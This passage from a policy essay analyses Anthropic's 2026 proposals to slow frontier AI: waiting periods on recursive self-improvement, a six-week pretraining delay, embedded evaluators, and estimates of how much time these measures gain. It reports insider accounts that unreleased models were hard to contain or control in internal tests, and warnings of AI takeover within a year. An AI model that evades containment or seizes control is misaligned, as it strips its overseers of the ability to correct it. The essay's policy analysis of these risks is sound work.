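A fixed limit also leaves out the trade-off between the two dangers. Suppose slowing for another six months would let China take the lead, adding five percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, but would cut the risk of losing control of AI by eight points. Democracies should then slow by more than their lead, but not if the extra slowing would cut the risk of losing control by only two points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits Amodei with moving towards this view in Part 2, where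 Amodei says that worries about China have to be balanced against the need for safety.

### The chief executives agree, and David Sacks dares them

Three rival executives endorsed Amodei's essay within nine hours. Elon Musk, who had not joined earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to give outside evaluators similar access at OpenAI. In an interview released the same day, he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis called the direction correct but thought the details needed working through.

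In their statements, none of them said how much anyone would slow down, or when. Nobody had defined a pace that would be too fast, so Google could release four versions of Gemini 4 in quick succession that autumn without contradicting Hassabis. The endorsements weren't entirely independent either, since Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*).

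At Davos in January, Amodei was very confident that he and Hassabis could work out a slowdown if China were not competing with them. By September, the heads of all the main American developers publicly supported one. Their agreement removed one excuse for not drafting terms, though competition law remained an obstacle.

David Sacks, President Trump's former "AI czar", dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He wanted them to ask for nothing in return, and thought product liability, rather than government approval, should discipline AI companies, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

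Sacks had a point, since a company that believes its next model needs more safety work can do that work without a law, and its willingness to give something up is good evidence of sincerity. But a company may also refuse because it believes that slowing down alone would let a less careful rival take the lead. Sacks had also joined others that day in warning that a slowdown would let America's adversaries catch up. By that reasoning, he was daring the companies to do something harmful. Liability alone would not be enough, for the same reasons that negligence law is a poor guard against extinction. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

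Karpf questioned who would enforce the plan. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf pointed out that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose severe penalties. Evaluators at Anthropic would be there by invitation. They would also work beside people paid far more (entry-level jobs at the company were advertised at around $400,000), and many would eventually apply for jobs there themselves. Karpf thought the arrangement would end up like Enron's with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose Enron's fraud.

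METR's record so far is better than that. It has published findings that Anthropic might not have welcomed, including that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic decided what METR could see and how much of the evidence the public could read, so Karpf's worry about authority applies even if the evaluators are honest.

Karpf also thought that Amodei was sincere but "not worried enough to delay going public". Anthropic sold shares to the public ten weeks after the essay, while OpenAI postponed its own sale. Selling shares gives the company thousands of new owners who will lose money if it slows down. The sale doesn't by itself make a model more dangerous, and the money could pay for safety research.

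### The November essay

In Part 2, Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. The pacing element would let the government block a company from training or deploying a model that reached a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security. In June he had written mainly about a power to block deployment. The power he proposed in November would also cover training and internal use, so a company could not avoid the rules by not releasing a model.

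Under the speed limit, a company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially. Amodei thinks that full recursive self-improvement may soon be possible and that it would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to do it.

Anthropic will try a 14-day version of the rule alone. The rule applies only to capability research, so staff can use the new model for safety work from the first day. It would slow the loop and give alignment researchers a two-week head start with each model.

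The company's other unilateral step was to delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei explained that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for the next generation than it had at the time. No incident had prompted the delay. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

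Anthropic therefore stopped because it judged that its safeguards were not good enough for the model it was about to train, not because powerful AI was a certain number of months away or because a test showed that an existing model had crossed a threshold. This is close to what Anthropic promised in its 2023 scaling policy, except that nothing obliged the company to stop this time and outsiders don't know what standard it has to meet before restarting.

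Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that Anthropic gave anything up. StanislavKrym (2026) reposted the announcement on LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, and one commenter asked whether the company had finished pretraining one set of models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Amodei wrote that the embedded evaluators had begun work, and they could answer the first commenter's question by comparing the company's earlier training schedule with what it did.

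Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would be half its lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both acknowledged the competitive costs of slowing down. Investors did not seem worried. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for less than two weeks and may have risen for other reasons.

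### How much time the measures gain

Delaying one part of development usually delays the final result by much less. Suppose research goes 1.5 times as fast with a new model as with the previous one. During a 60-day wait for the new model, researchers using the older one do work that would have taken 40 days with the new one, so the company loses 20 days. If the same wait recurred with each of six generations of models, the company would lose 120 days in total. With 14-day waits, it would lose 28.

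Lifland's group made more detailed estimates with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, as did Gould and Bostock (2026) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Anthropic is doing it | 2–3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait for every frontier model | Anthropic is trying it | About 2 weeks to fully automated AI research (Lifland); 37 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
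| 60-day wait | Proposed for legislation | 126 days to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60–90 day wait | Proposed for legislation | About 2 months to fully automated AI research; 3.5–5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |

The figure for the six-week delay is surprisingly low. Anthropic did not stop its research, so its staff can keep improving their methods during the wait, and the run that starts in January should produce a better AI model than a November run would have. Lifland thinks the model behind the figure slightly underestimates the delay's effect. Even if the true figure were five times as high, the delay would gain only about two weeks.

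In September, Amodei worried that a swarm might be able to take over the internet in 6 to 12 months, which put the earliest date in March 2027. The six-week delay is about a quarter of the shorter period and an eighth of the longer one, but the training run could restart in January, two months before that window opens. The delay gives Anthropic's engineers some time to secure the next model, but it does almost nothing to postpone the date by which the rest of the world has to be ready.

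None of the measures provides the "extra year or two" that Amodei first argued for. In Gould and Bostock's model, a 14-day wait produces 37 days of delay, about a tenth of a year, and a 60-day wait produces 126 days, about a third. Between those two points, each extra day of waiting adds nearly two days of delay. If that rate continued, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. An agency could extend the wait that far under Amodei's proposal, but a year's delay would use up the whole lead over China even if that lead were 12 months, the upper end of his range.

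These estimates depend on the model of one group, which expects very fast progress. After METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. If AI contributes less to its own development than they think, automated research will come later, but a waiting period will also delay it less, because researchers lose little by using an older model.

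Häggström was scathing about the 14-day promise. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's plan to slowing to 50. After reading Part 2, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He assumed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond anyone's control and that no progress would happen during the waits, which gave a total delay of 6 × 14 = 84 days. Gould and Bostock's estimate is less than half that.

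He objected even more to Anthropic adopting the longer wait only if its competitors did. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever anyone else does. His principle applies at any date. It seems right when the company's own system would cause the disaster and nobody else is about to build a similar one. It is less clearly right when a rival would cause the same disaster a month later, because stopping might gain very little time, although the company would at least not be responsible.

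The alignment researcher Paul Christiano warned in November of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*. In September, Amodei had given the same time frame for a less extreme danger, but concluded that a pause was undesirable. Both men think danger may be less than a year away, so their timelines can't explain why Christiano wants to stop and Amodei wants to slow down. They differ over how bad that danger is, and perhaps over how much safety work a developer can do while it keeps training.

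### When Anthropic would stop

Six days before Part 2 appeared, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told Axios that these models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others thought training should stop.

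Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. They could still use such models to build stronger ones, and Anthropic's wait would restrict that for only 14 days. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Amodei's condition for stopping is that Anthropic no longer believes safe AI is possible. This condition is about risk and includes no date. Anthropic would have to stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible, even if dangerous AI were 30 years away. The condition would let it continue as long as it thought safe AI was possible, even if it expected powerful AI next month.

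Mowshowitz thinks Amodei has to believe that good engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because Anthropic's strategy makes no sense otherwise. Amodei asserts that belief more than he argues for it. He also concedes in a footnote that his strategy of leading by example, the "Race to the Top", still works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. That weakens one reason for not slowing down alone, although a company that fell behind would have less influence.

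LessWrong commenter Roger Dearnaley gave a simple defence of continuing. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% if Anthropic builds advanced AI first and 60% if anyone else does. Stopping alone then looks like a mistake. But Anthropic might not finish first even if it continues. If taking part raises its chance of finishing first by about 33 percentage points, the chance of a good outcome rises by a third of 20 points, or just under seven. If its participation also makes everyone hurry, and that lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than that, the world would be safer without Anthropic in the race.

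The condition also leaves out how long safety would take. Suppose Anthropic believes that it could make superintelligence safe with ten more years of research, but expects someone to build it in two. It wouldn't have to stop, because it still believes that safe AI is possible, even though it expects the safeguards to be eight years late. Hubinger's admission that there was no plan yet and the employees' fears about particular models are also compatible with that belief. A condition that accounted for the forecast would require Anthropic to stop when it no longer expected to have adequate safeguards before it built the systems that needed them.
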